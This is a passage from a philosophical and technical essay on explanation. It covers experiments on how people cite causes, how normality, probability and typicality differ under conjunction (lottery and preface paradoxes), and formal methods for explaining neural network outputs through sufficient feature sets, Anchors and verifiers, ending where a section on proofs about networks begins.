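Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, asked what listeners learn when someone cites a cause. In one version of their first experiment, two balls, A and B, roll towards a third ball, E. Each must first pass a blocker. One blocker lets a ball through 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. In some set-ups E goes through a gate only if both balls get past, while in others one is enough. Participants saw both balls get past and chose between the explanations "because ball A went through" and "because ball B went through". Another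 version replaced the blockers with a boss's instructions about which of two employees could enter an office with a motion detector.

Of the 154 participants included in the analysis, 89 per cent cited the abnormal cause when both causes were needed for the outcome, but only 32 per cent did when either was enough. They then learned which cause a fictional participant had cited, and judged whether it was the abnormal one on a scale where 100 meant certainly abnormal. The average rating was about 85 when both causes were needed and 41 when either was enough.

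The second experiment, with 143 participants, tested the reverse inference. Participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to work out whether the outcome had needed both causes. On a scale where 100 meant that it certainly had, they averaged 74 if Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 if he cited the normal one. When participants themselves chose which cause to cite, 87 per cent cited the abnormal cause when both were necessary, and 33 per cent did when either was enough. If the two set-ups are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or 0.725, for an abnormal cause, which is close to the observed 74. Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 for a normal cause, which is 1 minus 0.725, but the rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Listeners therefore drew a weaker conclusion from a normal cause than they should have.

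### Normal outcomes of abnormal causes

An effect can be normal given its cause even when the cause is abnormal. A cover on Anna's lawn is unusual, but if there is one, the grass is normally dry. The default conditional "if A, then normally B" concerns how normal B is given A, not how normal A is. If B is abnormal, any A from which B normally follows must be abnormal too. Otherwise A would hold in one of the most normal situations of all, B would hold there as well, and B would not be abnormal.

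Boutilier and Becher's preference for plausible explanations doesn't conflict with the experiments either. They prefer rain to an exploding milk tanker as an explanation when we don't know which occurred, whereas Kirfel and colleagues' participants knew that both balls had got past the blockers.

The theory even gives the majority's answers if we apply it to what a viewer expects before the balls reach the blockers, assuming she expects the likely ball to get past and the unlikely one to stop.

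When the outcome requires both balls to get past, she expects E to stay where it is. She already expects the likely ball to get past, so only learning that the unlikely one did would change her mind, which is why only the unlikely ball predicts the outcome.

When one ball getting past is enough, either ball would predict the outcome. But Boutilier and Becher also require the explanans and the explanandum to have the same status in her beliefs. She expects E to go through the gate and the likely ball to get past, but believes the unlikely one won't, so only the likely ball qualifies as an explanation.

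Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking does worse when one ball is enough. Both causes then have the same witness, the situation in which neither ball gets past, so they tie. Yet 73 per cent of the participants who watched the balls in this set-up cited the likely one.

Probabilities can produce the same pattern without any normality ordering. Kirfel and colleagues calculate how much each ball's passage would change the chance of the outcome. When both balls must pass, the unlikely ball changes it by 0.8 and the likely ball by 0.2. When one is enough, the figures are reversed. So the ball experiment doesn't show that people rely on normality rather than probability.

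The pen case is harder to explain by probability, or by an ordering based only on what people expect, because the professors in the story take pens all the time. The professor's act is abnormal because it breaks a rule. In Kirfel and colleagues' first experiment, disobeying the boss affected people's choices about as much as getting past an unlikely blocker. An ordering that fits these answers has to treat both broken rules and rare events as abnormal.

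Halpern and Hitchcock leave others to decide which norms should count. Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, complains that theories of causation often appeal to normality without analysing it, and argues for a single notion in place of separate statistical and prescriptive ones. Even with such an analysis, it would be odd if the department's rule were part of why the desk was empty, because the same two people took the same two pens with or without the rule. The rule helps determine who is to blame, and the participants may have been answering that question instead.

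## How probability, typicality and normality differ on conjunctions and new information

Philosophers disagree about what makes an outcome normal, but default conditionals obey the same core rules whichever account is right. High probability and typicality obey weaker rules. The table compares the four relations. Depending on the column, "supports" means "entails", "makes highly probable", "makes typical" or "makes normal". The columns for probability and typicality use a fixed cut-off, such as a probability of at least 0.99 or a share of exceptions below 0.01.

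| Rule | Entailment | High probability | Typicality | Normality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A supports C, then A and any further premise B support C | Yes | No | No | No |
| If A supports B and A supports C, then A and B together support C | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| If A supports B and B supports C, then A supports C | Yes | No | No | No |
| If A supports B, and A and B together support C, then A supports C | Yes | No | No | Yes |
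| If A supports B and A supports C, then A supports "B and C" | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Probability and typicality give the same answers here because, with a fixed cut-off, both depend only on how large the set of exceptions is relative to the whole.

### A thousand mornings and a thousand tickets

Suppose a sprinkler runs on 1,000 mornings, and on each of them the grass gets wet with probability 0.999. The probability that it gets wet on all 1,000 depends on how the failures are related:

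- If the only possible fault is a burst water main that would spoil every morning at once, the probability is 0.999.
- If the mornings are independent, it is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.37.
- If exactly one morning has to fail, it is 0.

The case in which exactly one morning fails is like a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, but they can't all lose. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, recounts that Henry Kyburg first presented this puzzle in 1959 and later used a million tickets. Kyburg concluded that we may accept each of two statements without having to accept their conjunction, and he called the habit of requiring the conjunction "conjunctivitis". One could instead refuse to believe that any particular ticket will lose, but Kyburg replied that such a high standard would leave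 us with almost no beliefs about the world.

Hempel found the same feature in his statistical explanations. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 different sequences of results. Whichever sequence occurs, the other 1,023 do not, and each of those had a probability of 1023/1024 of not occurring. Hempel's model therefore explains each of these 1,023 facts. But their conjunction is equivalent to the occurrence of the remaining sequence, which had a probability of 1/1024, so the model doesn't explain the conjunction. Hempel thought this was inevitable when the explanans supports the explanandum only inductively.

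This result seems right for the independent mornings. The probability that the grass gets wet on at least 995 of them is above 0.999, so the running sprinkler explains why the grass was wet on any given morning and why it was wet on nearly all of them. The grass was less likely than not to get wet on every morning, and luck is part of the reason it did.

The lottery is a harder case for Hempel. If ticket 7 wins, his model explains why each of the other 999 tickets lost, but not why they all did, even though there are no further losses to explain. This is because he counts the 0.999 probability of each loss as high enough, but the 0.001 probability of all 999 losses as too low. Railton avoids the problem because he doesn't require a high probability, and Kitcher avoids it because he would deny that a truly random draw explains any single loss.

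### How exceptions add up

Typicality has the same weakness, but we can put a limit on it. Take *n* properties, and let E<sub>1</sub>, …, E<sub>n</sub> be the sets of cases that lack each one. Suppose each of these sets has a share of at most ε. A case lacks the conjunction of the properties if it belongs to at least one of the sets. The size of several sets taken together is never more than the sum of their sizes, so

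μ(E<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ E<sub>n</sub>) ≤ μ(E<sub>1</sub>) + … + μ(E<sub>n</sub>) ≤ *n*ε.

The joint share reaches *n*ε when every set has share ε and no two sets overlap. This happens in the lottery, where the joint share is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

A conjunction of even two typical statements can fail to be typical. Crane and Wilhelm imagine 100 possible worlds and call a statement typical if it is false in fewer than 10 of them. If two statements are each true in 91 worlds but are both true in only 90, their conjunction is false in 10 worlds and so is not typical.

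For gases, the limit is very high. For a billion boxes of a million particles each, the share of joint arrangements in which any box is more than one percentage point away from an even split is at most a billion times 3 × 10<sup>−87</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>−78</sup>, which easily meets Goldstein's criterion. But if each cell fails in a share 10<sup>−4</sup> of cases, *n*ε reaches 1 at 10,000 cells. We may then have a typicality explanation for each cell's success but not for the success of all 10,000.

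A pattern can be typical even when its details are not. Hubert mentions a series of 10,000 coin tosses that gave 5,067 heads. The proportion of heads is within three percentage points of one half in all but about 2 in a billion of the possible sequences. Yet any exact sequence is extremely atypical, including the one that occurred.

The problem does not arise if typicality is defined by comparing cardinalities instead of measures, as Crane and Wilhelm allow for infinite sets. If two sets of exceptions each have a smaller cardinality than the whole set, their union does too, so two typical properties are always typical together.

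The limit *n*ε also holds for probabilities, an idea Makinson traces to George Boole and the philosopher Ernest Adams. He compares conjoining conclusions to compressing an image, where each step may lose a little, so we should start with very probable premises and not conjoin too often. The loss from adding a premise has no such limit. If the probability of C given A is even slightly below 1, one further premise can reduce it to 0.

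### Conjoining what is normal

Default conditionals allow conclusions to be conjoined without loss. If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then A ⇒ (B and C), because B and C each hold in all the most normal situations where A holds, and so their conjunction does too. The same reasoning works for any number of conclusions.

Suppose that, given a fair draw, each lottery ticket normally loses. Then normally they all lose, which is impossible because one must win. So at least one ticket's loss is not normal. If the ordering ranks all tickets alike, no ticket's loss is normal. Otherwise it must rank some tickets differently from others, for instance by making it normal for ticket 1 to win, although nothing about the draw distinguishes that ticket.

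Treating the tickets alike fits Smith's account of normic support, on which a win needs no special explanation. But it also means the draw doesn't predict ticket 7's loss, so "it was only one ticket in a thousand" is not a predictive explanation of why it lost, although many people would accept that answer.

The independent mornings raise the opposite worry, because if the grass is normally wet on each of them, then normally it is wet on all 1,000, although there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is dry. Makinson's paradox of the preface, from 1965, has the same form. An author believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that some errors must remain. Makinson holds that she can be rational even though her beliefs can't all be true. He concludes that inferring a conjunction from its parts is unreliable in everyday reasoning as well as in reasoning with numbers.

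A defender of the rule can say that "normally" means "when nothing goes wrong", and if nothing goes wrong on any morning, the grass is wet on all of them. This answer works less well for Boutilier and Becher, who use the same kind of ordering to represent what a person believes. Anna would have to believe that the grass is wet every morning, even though she ought to bet against it.

### Adams's logic of arbitrarily high probabilities

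Adams kept the conjunction rule while still basing it on probability. His test doesn't require a rule to preserve a fixed probability; a rule is sound if we can make the conclusion's probability as close to 1 as we like by making the premises' probabilities close enough to 1. More exactly, for every *t* below 1 there must be an *s* below 1 such that the conclusion has a probability of at least *t* whenever each premise has a probability of at least *s*.

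The conjunction rule passes because, with *n* premises, we can take *s* = 1 − (1 − *t*)/*n*, and the exceptions then add up to at most 1 − *t*. To guarantee a probability of 0.99 for a conjunction, each conclusion needs a probability of 0.995 if there are two and 0.99999 if there are 1,000. The rule that any premise may be added fails because, for any *s* below 1, a new premise can leave only the exceptions.

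Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, list six core rules for default conditionals:

- A ⇒ A.
- Logically equivalent premises have the same consequences.
- If A ⇒ B and B entails C, then A ⇒ C.
- If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then A ⇒ (B and C).
- If A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, then (A or B) ⇒ C.
- If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then (A and B) ⇒ C. This is cautious monotonicity.

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor proved in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* that a set of default conditionals obeys these rules exactly when some ordering of situations produces it. They noted that Adams had already studied the same system using probabilities.

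Anna's ordering of situations on her lawn shows why the two approaches agree. We can give each situation at rank *k* a probability proportional to δ<sup>*k*</sup>, where δ is a small number. The most normal situation with rain has wet grass and is at rank 1, while the most normal one with rain and dry grass is at rank 3. The probability of dry grass given rain is therefore roughly δ<sup>3</sup>/δ = δ<sup>2</sup>, or about one in a million if δ is 0.001. As δ approaches 0, the probability of B given A approaches 1 for exactly those conditionals A ⇒ B that are true in the ordering.

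No fixed cut-off *t* between 0 and 1 can do the same. In a lottery with at least 1/(1 − *t*) tickets, each ticket has a probability of at least *t* of losing, but the probability that they all lose is 0. Chaining also fails. With a cut-off of 0.9, B may have a probability of 0.9 given A, and C a probability of 0.9 given A and B, but C may have a probability of only 0.81 given A. A cut-off of exactly 1 would satisfy the rules, but only by excluding every exception with a positive probability. Hawthorne and Makinson's *The quantitative/qualitative watershed for rules of uncertain inference* (2007) describes where the rules for numerical and qualitative reasoning differ. A fixed cut-off does preserve a weaker rule, which lets us conjoin two conclusions if one of them is certain.

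Makinson objects that Adams restores conjunction without qualification and so brings back the lottery paradox. This is true if someone applies the rule to premises that merely have a probability of 0.999. But the premises about the 1,000 tickets can't all have probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, because the tickets' chances of winning must add up to 1. The more serious limitation is that actual explanations have particular probabilities, and Adams's test doesn't settle whether 0.999 is high enough. *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (Lin and Kelly, 2011) defends rules for accepting uncertain statements that avoid the paradox and validate exactly Adams's logic, so a fixed cut-off isn't the only way to get from probabilities to beliefs.

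### The bird and the penguin

Suppose we know that birds normally fly, all penguins are birds, and penguins normally don't fly. If we learn that Tweety is a bird, we expect it to fly. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we should give up that expectation, though we still accept everything we knew about birds.

The three statements imply that birds are normally not penguins. All the most normal birds fly. If a penguin were among them, it would also be among the most normal penguins, since all penguins are birds, and so it would not fly.

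Unrestricted chaining fails for the same reason. Penguins are birds and birds normally fly, but penguins normally don't. Kraus and colleagues show that, given the other rules, accepting unrestricted chaining would amount to allowing any premise to be added without losing the conclusion.

Other new information should not make us give up a conclusion. If birds normally have feathers, learning that Tweety has feathers should not make us doubt that it flies. Cautious monotonicity guarantees this, because it lets us keep our conclusions when we learn something we already expected. With a fixed probability cut-off, we can lose a conclusion even then, though its probability falls only slightly. Suppose that 90 of 100 birds fly and 90 have feathers, and that the 10 without feathers all fly. Then 80 of the 90 feathered birds fly, which is about 89 per cent and just below a cut-off of 90 per cent.

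If a share ε of birds can't fly and a share *g* belong to some class, at most ε/*g* of that class can't fly. For example, if 1 per cent of birds can't fly and half of all birds are female, at most 2 per cent of female birds can't fly. If a class is rare, as penguins may be, ε/*g* can exceed 1, in which case it's possible that none of the class can fly. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity is meant to deal with such classes.

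Some new information is neither expected nor surprising, such as learning that a bird is green. The six core rules don't let us infer from "birds normally fly" that green birds normally fly. We can infer this if the ordering gives every situation a rank and some of the most normal birds are green, because the most normal green birds are then among the most normal birds, which all fly. Lehmann and Magidor argue that any reasonable method of drawing default conclusions should correspond to a ranked ordering. They propose one called rational closure, which in effect treats each situation as being as normal as the given conditionals allow. *Entailment with near surety of scaled assertions of high conditional probability* describes a logic of high probabilities that is equivalent to rational closure.

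Even rational closure loses some support that it should keep. Learning that Tweety is a penguin gives us reason to doubt that it flies, but not that it has feathers. Lehmann and Magidor acknowledge that, under rational closure, an exceptional class does not inherit the wider class's other normal properties. Once penguins count as abnormal birds, we can't infer that they normally have feathers unless we add this as a separate conditional. "Because it's a bird" would then not explain a penguin's feathers, although it seems as good an explanation for a penguin as for a robin.

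### Joining explanations of separate events

Separate events often have separate explanations. If A entails B and C entails D, then A and C together entail B and D. The other three relations don't guarantee this, because each explanans adds new information to the other explanation. In Anna's ordering, the grass is normally wet when the sprinkler runs. Suppose also that a covered lawn is normally free of leaves. It doesn't follow that a covered lawn with the sprinkler running is normally wet and free of leaves, since the cover normally keeps the grass dry. The conjunction rule applies only to conclusions from the same explanans.

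Information about a whole series of events can also affect the explanation of each one. Suppose Anna's sprinkler ran on 1,000 mornings, and a neighbour reports that the grass stayed dry on exactly one of them, without saying which. If all the mornings are equally likely to be the dry one, the probability that the grass was wet on any given morning is still 0.999. But if her ordering treats the mornings alike, the 1,000 possible situations, each with a different dry morning, are now equally normal, so wet grass no longer normally follows for any of the mornings.

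On Hempel's requirement of high probability, the sprinkler can still explain each wet morning. But on Boutilier and Becher's theory, Anna can no longer predict wet grass on any particular morning from the sprinkler. It seems wrong that she should lose 999 explanations because of one unidentified failure. She could keep them by ignoring the neighbour's report when she considers a single morning, but the theory requires her to test explanations against everything she believes.

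## Explaining a model's output by a set of input features

A neural network's output, unlike the behaviour of Kitcher's electrons, always has an explanation that entails it, namely the full calculation. That explanation is too long for a person to learn much from, so the dispute is over whether shorter explanations must also guarantee the output.

One way to shorten the explanation is to treat the network as background and cite only some of the input's features. A feature is a part of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, a word in a review or an applicant's income. Such an explanation covers a single output, not the network's average accuracy, and leaves out the internal mechanisms that produced the output.

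### Sufficient feature sets

Let *f* be a model and *v* the input it received. A set S of features is sufficient if every input *x* that agrees with *v* on S gets the same output as *v*. If S is sufficient and the background assumptions T describe the model and the possible inputs, then T and the values of the features in S entail the output. The set of all features is trivially sufficient, so researchers look for minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if we remove any feature, and often call them "abductive explanations". *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) represents classifiers (models that sort inputs into classes) as logical formulas. Minimal sufficient sets then correspond to prime implicants, which are conjunctions that entail the formula but would not if we dropped any part.

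A tiny network can compute the function *f* = (a AND b) OR c, where each feature is 0 or 1. It first computes *h* = max(0, a + b − 1) and then outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − *h* − c). Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, use nearly the same function to show that neural networks can compute logical formulas.

Suppose the input is a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, so the output is 1. The set {a, b} is sufficient, because the output is 1 whenever a and b are both 1. It is also minimal, because neither feature is sufficient alone. If we fix only a, then b and c could both be 0, and the output would be 0. If we fix only b, then a and c could both be 0, and the output would again be 0.

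The table gives the probability that the output is 1 when we fix some features at their actual values and draw the others at random. In the middle column, every free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the last column, b has a 95 per cent chance of being 1.

| Features we fix | All free features 50/50 | b is 1 in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.7375 |
| a = 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
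| a = 1, c = 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the true fact that c = 0 to {a} lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.5, or from 0.975 to 0.95. Adding it to {a, b} still leaves a set that entails the output, since entailment is monotonic. Support from normality would also remain when c = 0 is added to {a}. If b is normally 1, whatever a and c are, then the output is normally 1 when a = 1, and also when a = 1 and c = 0.

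The set {a} faces a problem because whoever explains the output usually knows the whole input. Under Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity for statistical explanations, we can cite a probability only if it stays the same in every narrower class to which we know the case belongs. The narrowest such class here contains only inputs identical to this one, and the model outputs 1 for all of them. A set therefore meets the requirement only if it gives the output probability 1. If every combination of features has some chance of occurring, only sufficient sets do this, so an explanation of a deterministic model's output for a known input must entail the output. Someone who accepts {a} as an explanation has to reject Hempel's requirement, perhaps by judging the explanation, as Gärdenfors would, from the standpoint of a listener who hasn't seen the input.

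An output can have several minimal sufficient sets. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud 2024) gives the example of a classifier that computes "p OR q" for an input in which both are 1. Either feature alone guarantees the output, so {p} and {q} are both minimal sufficient sets. But the output would have been the same if p had been 0, with q still 1. A sufficient set therefore need not contain anything that made a difference, just as Suzy's throw makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks if Billy's rock is right behind it.

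### Features that depend on one another

The set {a} can be sufficient if some inputs never occur. Suppose a means that a patient is pregnant and b means that the patient is over five years old. Then we know that a = 1 implies b = 1, and given this knowledge, a = 1 alone entails the output. Cooper and Amgoud consider a definition that requires the output to stay the same only for inputs that satisfy the known constraints.

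Considering only inputs that can occur makes sufficient sets smaller, but it can also admit features that the model ignores. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the output is 1 exactly when p is 0, and the model ignores a second feature, q. However, p is never 1 when q is 0, so q = 0 guarantees the output 1. For an input where both features are 0, {q} is therefore a minimal sufficient set. Cooper and Amgoud call this explanation "superfluous". It resembles the falling barometer, which would entail the storm if a strict law connected them but still would not explain it.

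To fix this, they prefer explanations that apply to more of the possible inputs. "p = 0" applies wherever "q = 0" does, and also when q is 1, so they keep {p} and discard {q}. This works in the example, but if p and q always had the same value, both sets would apply to the same inputs and both would remain. To find out which feature the model uses, we would have to change p, leave q alone, and run the model on an input that never occurs, which is easy to do with a model but not with the weather.

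Constraints can also produce an enormous number of explanations. Suppose a model outputs the value of feature 21, which is constrained to be 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 features are 1. If all 21 features are 1, then feature 21 alone is a minimal sufficient set, but so is any ten of the other 20, which adds 184,756 more sets. If we prefer explanations that apply more widely, only feature 21 remains.

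### Settling for a high probability

Wäldchen and colleagues call a set of features δ-relevant if fixing those features gives the model's actual output a probability of at least δ when the other features vary at random. When each of the other features is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as in the middle column of the table, {a} is δ-relevant for any δ up to 0.75.

The best-known method of this kind is Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin 2018), which can be used on models whose inner workings are unknown. It explains an output with a rule, such as "the review contains the words 'not' and 'bad'". To test whether this rule explains why a model rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, the method keeps these two words and replaces the others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. The rule is an anchor if the model still gives a positive rating with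 probability at least 0.95. To find an anchor, the method starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, sampling more inputs for the most promising candidates until a rule meets the threshold with high statistical confidence.

Anchors therefore involves two uncertainties. Even a correct anchor may have exceptions in up to 5 per cent of the altered inputs. The estimate that the anchor holds in at least 95 per cent of them may also be wrong, because it comes from a limited sample. More sampling reduces only the second uncertainty. The first would remain even if we knew the exact probability, because it concerns how strongly the rule supports the output.

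In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors helped people predict a model's outputs on new inputs more accurately and with less effort than explanations based on weighted sums of features did. Anchors can also reveal strange behaviour. When asked what animal a photograph showed, one model answered "dog", and the anchor was the word "What". The model also answered "dog" when asked about the floor.

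In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) object to explanations that fit both possible outcomes. They argue that if the same facts about an applicant are compatible with a bank's model approving a loan and with its refusing one, those facts offer no insight into why it refused. This is the argument from contrast again, and it seems to count against their own method too. To get shorter explanations, they compute δ-relevant sets, which can also fit both outcomes when δ is below 1. They can reply that their method at least establishes the probability rigorously, which answers doubts about its accuracy, but their objection was that the other outcome remains possible.

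Some contrastive questions can be answered with less than a sufficient set of features. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "beagle" rather than "cat", it is enough to find features that keep the score for "beagle" above the score for "cat", even if they don't rule out "fox". Guaranteeing this narrower result may take fewer pixels, so an explanation can sometimes be shortened without allowing exceptions.

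Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, checked how often the sets of pixels that Anchors finds are sufficient when the other pixels can change slightly. In samples of 100 images from each of three collections, the sets were sufficient for 25 per cent of handwritten digits, 17 per cent of traffic signs and 3 per cent of small photographs of objects. Anchors may still meet its own standard, which allows exceptions, but the results show that a rule that nearly always works in random tests is usually not a guarantee. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) describes a way to repair such sets for text by adding the fewest words needed to make them robust.

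The probability also depends on how the method alters the input. For photographs, Anchors keeps some regions and lays another image over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the results are "quite unrealistic", and some show parts of a beagle underwater or in the sky. The network still labelled these images "beagle" with high confidence, which helps show what it relies on. But a probability of 95 per cent over such images is weak evidence about photographs that people take. *GANchors* (2019) therefore uses generative models to produce more realistic alterations.

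### When new inputs overturn an explanation

Testing a set only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data, takes less computation. Suppose the sample for *f* = (a AND b) OR c contains three inputs with a = 1: (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). All three give the output 1, so {a} passes as sufficient. If we add (1, 0, 0), which gives 0, {a} no longer passes.

The explanation has become unacceptable although the model, the original input and the value of a have not changed. Leila Amgoud's *Non-monotonic explanation functions* (2021), which *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (2022) cites, takes its name from this sort of behaviour. However, the claim that a set is sufficient is defeasible here, not the support that the set gives to the output. If {a} had been sufficient for all inputs, no new input could have overturned that claim. Finding (1, 0, 0) showed that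 {a} had never guaranteed the output.

Cooper and Amgoud show that sampling greatly reduces the worst-case complexity of finding explanations, but the resulting explanations can lack a kind of coherence. Suppose a sample contains only (1, 1, 0), with output 1, and (0, 0, 0), with output 0. Then "a = 1" counts as an explanation of the first output and "b = 0" as an explanation of the second. Both apply to (1, 0, 0), where they support opposite outputs. Truly sufficient sets can't conflict in this way, because no input has two outputs.

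### What a guarantee costs

A set of features is not sufficient if even one input agrees with the original on those features but gets a different output. To show that a set is sufficient, we therefore have to rule out every such input. Cooper and Amgoud report that deciding whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete. No method can do this efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

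An exact check for a probability of 0.95 is harder than a check for a guarantee, because we have to count the exceptions instead of looking for one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is a δ-relevant set with at most *k* features is complete for the complexity class NP<sup>PP</sup>. The problem combines a search through possible sets with a count for each set.

Sampling makes the counting manageable if we accept misjudging sets whose probability is very close to δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however many features there are. Finding a small set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a set within a factor of *d*<sup>1−α</sup> of the smallest, where *d* is the number of features and α is any number above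 0. Citing the entire input is already within a factor of *d* of the smallest nonempty set, so this result rules out almost any useful general guarantee about size.

These are worst cases, and simpler models are easier to explain. For decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests on its features, Izza and colleagues can efficiently find a δ-relevant set that stops being δ-relevant if any single feature is dropped. Such a set might still contain a much smaller δ-relevant set, because dropping one feature can lower the probability and dropping another can raise it again. This rarely happened in their experiments.

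For neural networks, the usual procedure starts with the whole input and tries letting one feature at a time vary, as in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026). At each step, a program called a verifier checks whether the output could change. If it couldn't, the procedure removes the feature from the explanation. Testing the features in a different order can produce a different minimal set.

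Bassan and colleagues illustrate how a verifier can prove a guarantee without trying every input. A small network receives the input (0, 1, 1) and gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. We fix the second and third features at 1 and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. One unit in the network computes 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network shows that class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55, so the network predicts class 2 whatever value the first feature takes.

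The ranges can be wider than the values the network can produce, so the verifier may fail to prove that a sufficient set of features is sufficient. The final explanation will still guarantee the output, but it may include features it doesn't need.

To save time, Bassan and colleagues first merge units that behave alike to make a smaller network. They keep track of the error this introduces, so that any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. They split the merged units only where necessary. This cut the average time to explain a digit's classification from 208 to 122 seconds, and a traffic sign's from about six and a half hours to just under three. Anchors took less than a second for either.

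### Larger networks and nearby images

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) extends guaranteed sets to larger networks by freeing many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately would be risky, because freeing two pixels together may change the output even if freeing either alone doesn't. In *f*, for example, when a = b = c = 1, we can free a or c without changing the output, but not both. The method therefore computes an upper limit on the combined effect of a group of pixels, and frees the group if an effect that large couldn't change the output.

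Their largest test used ResNet-2B, a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. The new method took about 32 minutes per image for its main search and freed an average of 476 or 241 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on the configuration, so the average explanation still contained more than half of the image. Boumazouza and colleagues believe these are the first explanations with formal guarantees for such a complex architecture, but ResNet-2B's largest layer has only about 100,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

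*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) describes guaranteed explanations that use conditions such as "*x*<sub>1</sub> is at least 3 and exceeds *x*<sub>2</sub> by at least 1", which can cover many more inputs than a list of exact values. But one of its methods also takes considerably longer to run as a network gets more layers.

Most of these guarantees also cover only images very close to the original. In FAME's tests on handwritten digits, no pixel could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ResNet-2B, the limit was 2/255. These pixels are therefore guaranteed to produce the label "7" only if the rest of the image stays almost the same.

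With this restriction, the background assumptions supply much of the explanation. If a network gives the same label to every image within the limit, the empty set is sufficient, because T alone entails the label. Boumazouza and colleagues leave images with empty explanations out of their averages for digits and traffic signs. So the better a network resists small changes, the fewer features the explanation needs, although we may still want to know why the network read the image as a 7. A wider limit would give a more informative guarantee, but a set that is sufficient within a narrow limit may not be sufficient within a wider one, and sufficiency becomes harder to prove.

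Allowing every possible pixel value would go too far in the other direction, since most of the resulting images would be noise. We want a guarantee for realistic images. Cooper and Amgoud's constraints can provide one when people can write down which inputs are possible, as with a few facts about a patient, but nobody has such a list for photographs. A generative model can supply realistic examples, but testing a set of features on examples gives only a probability. At present, then, an explanation of an image label either lacks a guarantee or has one that leaves out much of the range of realistic images.

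### A network as a set of default conditionals

Another approach is to describe what a network normally does. Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré (2021), in *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences*, run a trained network on a finite set of inputs and record how active each unit is. One input is a more typical horse than another if it activates the "horse" unit more strongly. "Horses normally have manes" is true if the most typical horses in the set have manes. "Typical" here refers to a normality ordering, not to the proportion of horses that have manes.

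They also translate the network itself into default conditionals. If a unit for manes feeds into the unit for horses with weight *w*, the translation contains the conditional "horses normally have manes" with weight *w*. A negative weight counts against the conditional. *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2020) illustrates such weights with employees. Having a boss counts 100 towards being a typical employee, being young counts −50 and attending classes counts −70. Bob has a boss, isn't young and doesn't attend classes, so he scores 100. Tom has no boss, isn't young and attends classes, so he scores −70. Bob is therefore the more typical employee.

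A unit in a network computes much the same sum and then applies a simple function to it, called an activation function. If that function always rises as the sum rises, and its values are greater than 0 and at most 1, the unit's activity ranks inputs in the same order as the weighted conditionals. Giordano and colleagues prove that the recorded behaviour of such a network is a model, in the logical sense, of its conditionals. The common activation function max(0, *x*) does not meet these conditions, because it is flat below 0 and can exceed 1. Giordano and colleagues also mention a more general result that uses a weaker notion of agreement.

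The translation doesn't directly explain outputs, because its conditionals go from class to features, as in "horses normally have manes". On Boutilier and Becher's account, explaining why the network classified an image as a horse would require a conditional from features to class, such as "things with manes and hooves are normally horses". The second kind of conditional doesn't follow from the first. For example, horses normally have four legs, but four-legged animals aren't normally horses.

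We can look for conditionals in the right direction by checking the recorded inputs, as Giordano and colleagues suggest for a network that learned family relationships. We could check whether the second person is normally old when the first person is old and the relationship is "husband". Such a conditional could support a predictive explanation even if some recorded inputs were exceptions.

How much a conditional like "horses normally have manes" would tell us depends on how inputs are ordered by typicality. If they are ordered only by how strongly they activate one unit, and no two inputs tie, the conditional's truth depends on the single horse picture that activates the unit most, however many other horses the network has seen. Adding a picture of a horse without a mane that activates the unit even more strongly would make the conditional false.

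## Proofs and heuristic explanations of network behaviour

A sufficient feature set explains a single output. Researchers also want to know why a network gives the right answer so often across all its inputs. A proof about the network's accuracy could explain this pattern by entailing it, and researchers have found such proofs for some very small networks.

### Proofs about networks that pick the largest number

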